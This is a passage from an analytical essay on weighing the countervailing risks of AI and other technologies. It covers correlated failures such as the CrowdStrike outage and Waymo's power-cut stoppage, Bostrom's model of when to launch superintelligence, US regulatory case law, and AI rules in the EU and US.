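Much of the danger in tests like AISI's July ones is a small chance of very large harm. Statisticians call this a tail risk, after the thin end, or tail, of the curve that plots how likely losses of each size are. AISI has found no harm from its July tests, so an analyst who counted only past damage would wrongly put their countervailing risk at zero.

### Steady gains and a possible disaster

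Suppose a system saves 100 lives a year but could fail in a way that kills 10,000 people. If *p* is the annual chance of failure, it breaks even when:

100 = 10,000*p*, and therefore *p* = 1%

The system saves a net 50 lives a year on average if its annual chance of failure is 0.5%, but causes a net 100 deaths a year if that chance is 2%. People see the gain every year and almost never see the failure. Even at 2%, the system has an 82% chance of running for ten years without failing. Its operators could then point to 1,000 lives saved and no deaths, although each further year of use would cause a net 100 deaths on average.

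It takes about 300 failure-free system-years (one system running for one year) to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance of failure is below 1%. If the annual chance were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* years without a failure would be 0.99^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 300. Showing that the annual chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 system-years.

That standard is very demanding. If the system is in fact safe, waiting 300 years to adopt it would mean 30,000 deaths it could have prevented. Someone who wants to save the most lives should accept the system if her estimate of the annual chance of failure, averaged over the values she thinks possible and weighted by their likelihood, is below 1%. Suppose she thinks 0.1% and 5% are equally likely. The average is 2.55%, so she should reject the system. If she then watches another country run it for 30 years without a failure,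 the probability that the true figure is 5% falls to about 18%, and the average falls to just under 1%. She can now accept the system after 30 years of evidence instead of 300, though she would have needed more if her starting guess had been more pessimistic.

Engineers can also study the parts of a failure separately. Suppose a disaster happens only when two safeguards fail in the same year, and each fails in fewer than 10% of years. About 30 years without a failure would be enough to show that rate for each safeguard. Multiplying the two rates puts the chance of both failing in the same year below 1%, but this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

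The size of the disaster is uncertain too. If one failure in ten killed 100,000 people instead of 10,000, the average toll would be 19,000 and the break-even chance would fall to about 0.5%. Some people would also count 10,000 deaths at once as worse than the same number spread over a century. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths, and an analyst should count those. The case for giving the deaths themselves extra weight is weaker, since a death is no worse for the victim when others die on the same day. Counting each death in a disaster twice would halve the break-even chance.

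### When many copies fail together

In a correlated failure, many copies of a system fail at once from a single cause. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use triage software that is down one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital loses the software on an average day, and ambulances can go to another. If all the failures come from one supplier's updates, every hospital loses the software on the same day, about once every three years.

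Each hospital's software is equally reliable whether the hospitals fail separately or together. But suppose a failure at one hospital harms one patient, while a failure everywhere harms ten patients per hospital because there is nowhere else to send them. The expected harm is then 365 patients a year if the hospitals fail separately and 3,650 if they fail together. Correlation also weakens the evidence of safety. If 300 copies run for a year without failing, they provide 300 system-years of evidence about independent faults, but only one year of evidence about a fault that would stop them all.

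On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open. The researchers had been probing hospitals' internet-connected systems at regular intervals, so they could see which ones stopped responding. At least 759 US hospitals lost some digital service, and more than a fifth of the outages they observed involved patient-facing services. The study measured interrupted services rather than injuries to patients, and its method can't detect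 trouble in systems that are invisible from the internet. To calculate the net risk of CrowdStrike's software, an analyst would need to know how much the outage harmed patients and how much harm the software had prevented by stopping attacks.

A staged release would have made the CrowdStrike failure much smaller. If the company had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. The other customers would have waited two hours longer for protection. The fault was an ordinary programming error, but AI systems could fail together in the same way, since many organisations use the same few models.

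### The stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that so many requested confirmation at once that replies were delayed. Cars waiting for a reply added to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

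Suppose a company has 800 cars and ten workers to help them. Each car normally asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a worker two minutes, so three workers would be enough. If a power cut makes every moving car ask once every half hour, the ten workers can still answer only 300 requests an hour. That is enough to keep about 150 cars moving, while the other 650 are stopped, waiting for help.

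The real stoppage was milder. According to Waymo figures cited in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), 829 cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes a total of 1,593 times. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases, which leaves up to 64 in which someone had to move it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The filing does not report whether anyone was harmed as a result.

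The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because staff had more urgent work than reporting every incident. It also acknowledges it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut, which would have jammed the streets anyway.

Compared with Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, one bad evening is a small harm. The city is more worried about a larger fleet in a worse emergency, such as an earthquake followed by fires. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block the roads in a disaster. The break-even method can estimate how much harm would cancel the cars' benefit. If a city's robotaxis prevent two deaths a year, and a major earthquake has a 2% chance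 of striking in any year, the cars would have to cause 100 additional deaths in the earthquake to break even. That seems unlikely for a fleet of 800, but less so for one of 20,000.

The city wants operators to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse them with the fire and police departments. It doesn't ask regulators to remove the cars. Planning and rehearsing would be a small burden compared with giving up the reduction in crashes.

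Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. That fix addresses one shared cause of failure, but others remain. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars got stuck on flooded streets in November 2026, causing traffic jams, and that Waymo suspended the service.

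The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that in December some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam means moving the cars in the right order, which he thinks may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Safety testing has the same problem, because a company can test one car at a dark junction thousands of times without learning what happens when 800 cars reach dark junctions together.

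### The precautionary principle

Many governments apply the precautionary principle to dangers that are serious but unproven. Under the version they adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

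Under the Rio version, a regulator could require staged updates or a manual backup for the system that saves 100 lives a year, without waiting for proof that the chance of failure exceeds 1%. Under the Wingspread version, the operator might have to collect 300 system-years of evidence before deploying it, and people the system would have saved would die in the meantime.

Wiener objects that precautions have countervailing risks too, and one of his examples is the police chase. Officers pursue a suspect to protect the public from further crimes, but chases can end in collisions. In California in 1994, 1,983 of 8,074 chases did, killing 39 people, 12 of them bystanders. Chasing and calling off the chase are both precautions, one against crime and the other against collisions, so someone who is told only to be cautious can't tell which to choose.

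Waymo's confirmation checks pose the same problem. Requiring more of them makes a mistake at a junction with failed traffic lights less likely, but a mass stoppage more likely. Giving the cars better information about power cuts could reduce both risks.

A defender of precaution can answer that irreversible harm deserves special weight, because people can correct a mistake only if they survive it. This argument is strong when a whole city or species is in danger. But in the example, the 100 deaths a year that the system would prevent are also irreversible.

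Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner gave a more empirical reply in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist, and found that only four were false alarms. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. Researchers later linked the vaccine to a few hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder. Another was saccharin, the sweetener that came under suspicion after the cyclamate ban. In most of the other cases the risk was real or still in dispute, or regulators had never acted on the alarm.

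This is good evidence against the claim that regulators constantly pursue imaginary dangers, but it only partly answers Wiener. He is concerned with real dangers whose removal creates new ones, and Hansen and Tickner classify such trade-offs separately, not as false alarms. A regulator could identify dangers without error and still do more harm than good by removing them.

Critics of toxic-waste clean-ups point to the workers who die doing them, which Wiener gives as an example of an exaggerated trade-off. Those workers would have faced some danger in other jobs, so only the difference in danger is a countervailing risk. Anyone who cites a side effect as a reason not to act should have to support it with the same kind of evidence as the danger the action is meant to reduce.

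### Hastening AI to reduce other catastrophic risks

The largest version of this problem concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It might kill everyone, but it might also protect humanity from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes, in which case delaying it would prolong those dangers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep large arsenals. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk, arises during a single change from one condition to another. A slower change doesn't in itself add to the risk, and careful preparation may reduce it. Binder (2021) weighs the two kinds of risk against each other in *A simple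 model of AGI deployment risk*.

Let *s* be the annual chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity, *R*~0~ the risk of launching superintelligence now, and *R*~1~ the risk of launching it in a year. Assume that a successful launch ends all the other dangers. Waiting a year then improves humanity's chance of survival if:

(1 − *s*)(1 − *R*~1~) > 1 − *R*~0~

If *s* is 0.1% and *R*~0~ is 20%, waiting is better if it brings the launch risk below 19.92%, so a year of safety research would only need to cut the risk by about 0.08 percentage points. Delay looks worse if the launch risk is already low or safety research has stalled. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to take a risk of a few percent.

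### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supports much less delay because he considers the life expectancy of people alive today and leaves future generations aside. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and likens a launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

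Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching at once is better than never launching when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore *x* < 97%

The limit is so high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

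Waiting a year is a closer contest. An immediate launch with a 20% risk gives each person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If everyone waits, each person lives 0.99 years on average during the delay. About 97.5% survive it and then face the reduced risk *R*~1~. The two choices are equal when:

0.99 + 0.975 × 1,400 × (1 − *R*~1~) = 1,120, which gives *R*~1~ ≈ 18%

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile for living people only if it removes at least about two percentage points of risk. The table compares this standard with the one for humanity's survival, again assuming that other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year.

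| Risk if launched now | Break-even risk after a year, for living people's lifespans | Break-even risk after a year, for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (even zero risk would not justify waiting) | 0.90% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 48.8% | 49.95% |

The two columns differ because about 2.5% of living people die during each year of waiting, while humanity as a whole faces only the assumed 0.1% risk. Most of the urgency in Bostrom's paper therefore comes from ordinary illness and ageing. He says he set aside the analysis of risks to humanity's survival, so we can't tell from his figures whether AI should be hastened because it could reduce other catastrophic risks.

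In Bostrom's model, some delay is still often best. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it widely.

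### Objections to the argument

Jan Kulveit argues in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that living people want more than long lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a patient may refuse surgery for reasons of her own. Bostrom replies that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He adds that he is working out one part of a complicated ethics and wouldn't endorse it as the whole. That is a fair defence, but it also means nobody should take the 97% figure as a recommendation.

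Another commenter points out that by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Others answer that people show little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels. But someone can care less about future people than about her own family and still think extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Giving future generations even modest weight would move the break-even point towards the right-hand column.

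The estimate of 1,400 years also assumes that only superintelligence can stop ageing. Bostrom acknowledges that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that other means would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. His conclusion depends heavily on the probability of such a breakthrough, but he does not estimate it.

The assumption that a successful launch ends the danger is also questionable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that an AI that reliably does what its operators want is less likely to seize power itself, but its operators can more easily use it to dominate everyone else. Many of the techniques for making AI obedient may therefore raise the risk of misuse. That risk would continue after the launch as a new state risk. If the new annual risk were as high as the old one, hastening superintelligence would not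 improve humanity's chances of long-term survival.

Nobody can build up 300 failure-free system-years for an event that happens once. Safety tests can help, but the tests in Bostrom's model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They could not show whether a year's work had cut the risk from 20% to 18%, and the decision depends on that difference. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. He writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65, so he is one of the living people whose interests Bostrom's model is meant to serve.

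A pause would be a safety measure with countervailing risks, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, a substitution effect. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be dangerously abrupt afterward. Enforcement might require an oppressive state, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks many of these problems would be avoided if only the leading developer paused, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up. It would also be short, since he estimates that the leading companies are only a few months apart.

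## What regulation requires to be counted

Bostrom can choose which side effects of a pause to include in his model, but a court may reject a government agency's decision if the agency ignores a serious side effect. Two American rulings from the early 1990s show how far an agency's duty to consider side effects extends. They concern older technologies, but the judges faced the same questions about baselines and substitution that arise with AI.

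### Asbestos and its substitutes

In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all products containing asbestos. The law allowed a ban only if no less burdensome measure would reduce the risk enough. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled largely in their favor in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

EPA had declined to weigh the harm substitutes might do, even when it knew they could cause cancer. It argued that it should act against a serious and well-understood danger without waiting for someone to measure the risk of every replacement. The judges answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its substitute causes it.

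Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected to prevent, but an engineering study commissioned by EPA did not establish whether non-asbestos linings would be safe. The court thought a ban looked reasonable for new cars, because manufacturers were already designing brakes without asbestos. But older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and a different lining might make them stop less well, so a ban that reduced risk in new cars could increase it in older ones.

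The judges were less careful with the figures for water pipes. EPA expected a ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives over 13 years. The court compared this with an estimate that plants making PVC, the likeliest substitute, caused up to 20 cancer deaths a year, or 260 over the same period. But that estimate covered all PVC production, and only deaths from the extra production caused by the ban should count against it. The ban's benefit would disappear if it raised PVC deaths by about 1.2%. If tighter controls had already cut those deaths to one a year, the increase would have to be about 23%. Nobody had estimated the actual increase, so the court's comparison didn't show that the ban was dangerous, although the court was right that EPA hadn't shown it to be safe.

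EPA had also compared only two scenarios, one with no new regulation and one with no asbestos. Manufacturers argued that stricter workplace rules could cut exposure from brakes by up to 90%. EPA estimated that the brake ban would save about 102 lives. If all those deaths came from workplace exposure and fell in proportion to it, a 90% cut would prevent about 92 of them, and the ban would prevent only about ten more. Someone who buys driverless vans without considering speed limiters makes the same mistake.

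The agency counted lives saved for only 13 years and treated any later ones as "unquantified benefits", although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. The court held that unquantified benefits can tip a close case but can't justify a regulation no matter how high its cost. The rule also makes sense for rare disasters that an AI system might cause or prevent. An analyst who can't put a figure on such a disaster should still consider it, but shouldn't let it settle every comparison.

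The ruling required EPA to examine a substitute only if an interested party produced credible evidence that it was dangerous. This is a practical answer to Wiener's problem of deciding which side effects deserve study, but it favours people who can afford to produce evidence. An asbestos company can commission a study of brake linings more easily than the drivers who might be hurt by them.

### Fuel economy and crash deaths

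The second case concerned NHTSA, which also sets fuel economy standards. In 1989 it decided to keep the standard for the 1990 model year at 27.5 miles per gallon instead of relaxing it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the standard would lead carmakers to sell smaller cars, in which people are more likely to die in a crash. NHTSA replied that no evidence showed such an effect.

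In *Competitive Enterprise Institute and Consumer Alert v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency (NHTSA). NHTSA had argued, among other things, that the average new car became only two pounds heavier between 1982 and 1987, while fuel economy improved. The judges called this the wrong comparison. Petrol had become cheaper and buyers wanted larger cars, so the average car would probably have gained more weight without the fuel economy standard. They also dismissed NHTSA's point about new cars having airbags and better brakes, since the standard had not caused either. A hospital would make the same mistake if it declared its triage software harmless because deaths had fallen since it was installed, when a new drug might explain the fall.

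The court required NHTSA to be candid about the deaths but left the choice to the agency. It said NHTSA could have accepted, for example, 200 to 500 deaths a year in exchange for importing 50,000 to 400,000 fewer barrels of oil, provided it admitted the trade-off. At $20 a barrel, even the most favourable combination of those hypothetical figures would save only $40,000 worth of oil per death, which most people would consider a terrible bargain.

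Chief Judge Abner Mikva dissented. He thought NHTSA had considered the problem and had reason to expect no change in the cars, partly because Ford had testified that the decision would not alter its production plans. Requiring an agency to count a risk may not change its decision. NHTSA reconsidered and kept the same standard, which the court upheld three years later, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1995). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's own account, *CEI's CAFE Litigation* (2011), stresses that the judges still found the agency's treatment of safety troubling.

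### Whether the benefits count too

The Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets air quality standards, but in a 2001 Supreme Court case, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the agency could still consider whether a standard would do more harm to health than good. His example was ground-level ozone, which people claimed helped prevent skin cancer and cataracts, so cleaner air might increase both. Rascoff and Revesz point out that he didn't mention that cleaner air might also bring other health benefits.

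Rascoff and Revesz regard this as typical. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which the government introduced to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. The bills Congress considered in the 1990s required agencies to look for new risks but did not mention such benefits. They attribute the omission to history, because the method developed mainly among people who wanted less regulation, first under President Reagan and then in the Republican Congress elected in 1994. Later supporters who did not share that aim kept the method unchanged.

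Graham and Wiener had defended the emphasis on new risks, and Rascoff and Revesz set out their argument in three steps:

1. Organised groups press officials to remove a risk from them, and the people to whom it moves often have no voice in the decision.
2. No comparable pressure produces unexpected benefits.
3. Officials who notice that a measure will benefit other people will ask those people for support, or trim the measure so that they get nothing free.

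The first step identifies a real problem, but it explains only risks that move to other people. It can't explain why a measure would create new risks more often than new benefits for the people it protects. Rascoff and Revesz add that rival groups usually contest a regulation, and that a group seeking one has good reason to recruit anyone else who would gain. The third step is the weakest, because an official who cuts sulphur dioxide from power stations may also cut greenhouse gases, and has no obvious way or reason to remove that benefit.

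Even if Graham and Wiener were right that ancillary benefits are rarer, that would only justify searching for new risks first, not leaving out a benefit the analyst already knows about. Leaving one out can reverse the conclusion of an analysis. *Ancillary Benefits Redux*, published in Resources, shows this for a 2018 proposal to replace limits on carbon dioxide from power stations with weaker ones. The savings to industry exceeded the harm if EPA counted only the lost reduction in carbon dioxide, but not if it also counted 1,400 deaths from the fine particles that extra coal burning would produce. The head of EPA's air office said that such effects should not count.

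A better objection to counting ancillary benefits is that something else might achieve them with less risk. Suppose triage software prevents two deaths by finding urgent cases, causes three by missing others, and prevents four by noticing dangerous combinations of drugs. Its net risk is minus three deaths. But if a simple drug checker could prevent the same four deaths and cause none, a hospital that bought the triage software instead would have one more death than if it had bought the checker. The analyst should still count the four prevented deaths for both options.

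### Circular A-4

Since 2003, Circular A-4 has told US agencies how to analyse major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews those regulations for the president, issued it while Graham ran the reviewing office. The circular asks agencies to consider "any important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks" and to apply the same standards of evidence to both. It tells them to start by listing these effects, leave out minor or highly speculative ones, and concentrate on those that could change the ranking of the main options.

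The Circular calls for a baseline forecast of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". The Biden administration replaced the Circular in 2023, though Hay and Xie (2023) found that the draft replacement kept many of the same ideas on baselines. The White House reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, in memorandum M-25-15.

The Circular's call for parity has not guaranteed it in practice. The 2003 version was in force when the EPA official rejected ancillary benefits in 2018. The Circular is guidance, so nobody can sue an agency merely for departing from it. It also covers only regulations. NHTSA would have to follow it in writing a major rule on driverless cars, but Waymo does not have to follow it before adding another thousand cars, nor does a hospital before buying software.

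### Waivers for federal agencies

A separate OMB memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, covers AI that federal agencies use themselves. If the AI significantly affects people's safety or rights, the agency must take precautions such as testing it before use, assessing its likely effects and providing human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a precaution for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would "increase risks to safety or rights overall".

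The word "overall" leaves a lot unspecified. Suppose a veterans' hospital has software that would prevent 40 deaths and cause 10 every three months. Three months of testing would reveal a fault, and fixing it would halve the deaths the software causes.

| Period from today | Deaths prevented on balance with a waiver | Deaths prevented on balance with testing first |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 120 | 105 |
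| Three years | 360 | 385 |

The waiver reduces risk over one year but increases it over three, so an official could choose the period that supports the decision they already wanted to make.

The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the chief AI officer the power to grant waivers, along with the tasks of removing barriers to AI and advocating its benefits within the agency. Its successor, M-25-21, keeps this combination. The agency prepares the evidence for a waiver, a risk assessment of the specific system, and the officer must report the waiver to OMB. But no outsider has to agree beforehand, and the people who would bear the extra risk have no formal say. The officer can also grant a waiver on the ground that compliance would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency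 operations", which doesn't require a comparison of risks.

### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices, including much medical software, usually manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. After adding a measure to control one risk, the manufacturer must review whether the measure has introduced "new hazards or hazardous situations" or changed the risks already estimated. If the maker of a triage system lowered its threshold to miss fewer emergencies, it would also have to assess the harm from the extra false alarms.

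The manufacturer makes that judgement under its own policy for acceptable risk, because the standard does not set a limit. Its evidence can include tests, published research and reports from users after the product goes on sale. The standard does not require the manufacturer to show that the software does better than the nurses or call staff it would assist or replace. The file can therefore list a new risk from the software without anyone comparing it to the errors those staff make.

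The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a device's remaining risks to be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible, but "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so the law doesn't require a safeguard that would do patients more harm than good. They must also evaluate clinical evidence and consider the alternative treatments now available. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an independent certification organisation (a notified body) then checks this work.

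This comparison is more complete than ISO 14971 alone requires, but it concerns the device when people use it for its intended purpose. Lost skill causes harm when the device is off, so a manufacturer could report the software's performance accurately without ever measuring that loss.

Harm to other patients is also easy to overlook. The regulation protects "other persons" as well as the patient, so an assessor could count people whose scans wait longer because suspected strokes go first. But a clinical study that enrolled only stroke patients would contain no data on those other people.

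### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. AI can fall into that category as a safety component, meaning a part that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure would endanger people or property. Examples include safety components used to manage road traffic or the water supply, and those in certain products that already need outside certification. The Act separately lists software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients.

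Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias, which the Act names. The Act has no similar requirement about deskilling. For many of the listed uses, including the ranking of emergency calls, the provider checks its own compliance. The Act's risk management rules do not require an estimate of how much harm the system prevents, so a provider can satisfy them without calculating net risk.

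An explanatory passage in the Act excludes components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. An AI program that guards a power company's computers would not count as high-risk on that ground, even if a faulty update could shut them down, as CrowdStrike's did to its customers' computers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly covers such software. From December 2027, it is due to require makers of digital products to limit the damage their products do to other services. However, it covers products on the market, so it may not apply to security software that a company writes purely for its own use.

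The AI Act takes effect in stages. Duties on the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The original text set August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A postponement would give providers time to prepare, but in the meantime people would use systems that nobody has had to assess under the Act.

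### Whether a safety label shields AI from scrutiny

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism". They are mainly concerned about military AI, where they think talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk persuades governments to accept systems that would fail a traditional safety assessment.

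They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate risks and a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

The charge is persuasive about who decides. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own limits, and M-25-21 lets an official responsible for promoting AI waive its safeguards. It also fits the exemptions, since neither M-25-21 nor the AI Act covers national security systems, the area that worries Khlaaf and West most. But civilian EU law often works the other way, because calling a component a safety component brings more duties, so a company may prefer to avoid the label.

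Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That difference justifies looking beyond averages, as Waymo's failures with school buses show. But where AI would replace people, the comparison should still include human performance, because the harm that people do is then the target risk.

A fixed limit can't do that job alone. Human driving in the US kills about 110 people per million each year, based on RAND's figure of 35,200 deaths and a population of about 320 million. Suppose a regulator allowed driverless cars only if they would kill fewer than ten people per million each year when they did all the driving. It would reject cars that killed 55 per million, even though human drivers kill twice as many. The limit would be useful as a target for improvement, or as a second test for systems that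 have already beaten the best alternative.

### Whether scrutiny ignores the harm done by delay

The opposite criticism is that regulators count the harm a new system might do and forget the people it would have protected while they studied it. The asbestos case shows that delaying a safety regulation can also leave people unprotected. Rothschild (2024) writes that after losing in court in 1991, EPA never again tried to use its power under the old law to prohibit a chemical. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and EPA issued a new asbestos ban in 2024. EPA estimated that the original brake ban would have saved about eight lives a year. The court did not have to estimate the loss from delay, which was probably smaller because carmakers were already abandoning asbestos and some replacement linings might have caused crashes.

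Officials can also use a demand for analysis to stall. In 1992 OMB suspended its review of a rule on more than 600 workplace air contaminants. It wanted the labour department to consider whether the rule's cost would make workers poorer and therefore less healthy. Rascoff and Revesz report that OMB backed down after objections in Congress, and that government auditors found it had applied the method incorrectly.

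AI rules do take account of delay in emergencies. Besides the waiver in M-25-21, the AI Act lets national authorities temporarily allow a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include "the protection of life and health of persons". In ordinary cases, though, nobody has to estimate how many people will be harmed while an assessment is under way.

The omission is clearest in proposals for testing general-purpose models. EU law requires official demands to be proportionate, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could apply to tests of dangerous capabilities. A test must be informative enough to be worth doing, there must be no less burdensome test that is equally informative, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information. The paper suggests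 starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more realistic ones if a model does well. In its example, a model first looks for software flaws after being given strong hints about where they are. If it fails even then, it is unlikely to succeed against real targets, and the regulator may not need the more burdensome test.

Starting with low-burden tests reduces delay, but Mougan and colleagues define burden mainly as money, staff time, computing and interference with the provider's business or its users. They do not include attacks that a delayed model would have helped defenders prevent, or the danger that a test can pose to outsiders, as AISI's did in July 2026. A regulator could add both to the burden without changing the rest of the method.

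Counting delay does not always favour speed. Suppose software will either prevent 60 missed emergencies a year or cause 30 more, and a six-month trial elsewhere would show which. Let *p* be the probability that it works. A hospital that installs it now and keeps it for ten years prevents, on average:

10 × (60*p* − 30(1 − *p*)) = 900*p* − 300 misses

If the hospital waits for the trial and installs the software only if it works, it prevents 9.5 × 60*p* = 570*p*. Waiting is better unless *p* is above about 91%, so the harm of delay would justify skipping the trial only if the hospital were very confident that the software works.

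The answer changes if the hospital can learn just as much by using the software as by waiting, and can remove it after six months if it fails. Installing it now is then better than waiting whenever *p* is above one-third, because the expected result in those six months is positive and the hospital gives up nothing later. This depends on the hospital measuring misses from the first day and being willing to remove a system that staff have come to rely on. A regulator who allows early use could make both a condition of approval, set a date for deciding whether to keep the software, and give that decision to someone other than the supplier.

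## A worked example of the full comparison

The hypothetical medical phone line described earlier is simple enough for a complete comparison. Its 10,000 callers include 100 with an emergency. Staff miss 20 of these and raise 990 false alarms, while an AI system would miss 10 and raise 1,980. All the numbers are invented. The comparison uses the present staff as its baseline and one missed emergency as its unit, so an entry of −1 means as much harm as one more missed emergency.

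### The account for 10,000 calls

Suppose the health authority judges 150 false alarms to be as bad as one miss. The 990 extra false alarms then do as much harm as 6.6 misses, so the gain in accuracy is equivalent to preventing 10 − 6.6 = 3.4 misses. The AI handles only 98% of calls because it is sometimes down, which reduces the gain to 3.3.

The other entries need further assumptions. The AI's false alarms send out about 970 more ambulances. If one trip in 1,000 delays another patient badly enough to equal a miss, crowding adds the equivalent of about one miss. The AI is off for 200 calls, two of them emergencies. If staff who have lost skill miss 30% of emergencies instead of 20%, that adds 0.2 misses. The line takes a million calls a year, and once in ten years a faulty update makes the software rate every call as mild for two days. That causes about 50 extra misses, or 0.05 per 10,000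 calls on average. The AI also shortens the queue, so one caller with an emergency gets through instead of hanging up.

| Entry | If 150 false alarms equal one miss | If 80 false alarms equal one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses avoided | +9.8 | +9.8 |
| Extra false alarms | −6.5 | −12.1 |
| Crowding that harms other patients | −1 | −1 |
| Lost skill when the AI is off | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Faulty update | −0.05 | −0.05 |
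| Faster answering | +1 | +1 |
| Net gain | about 3.1 | about −2.6 |

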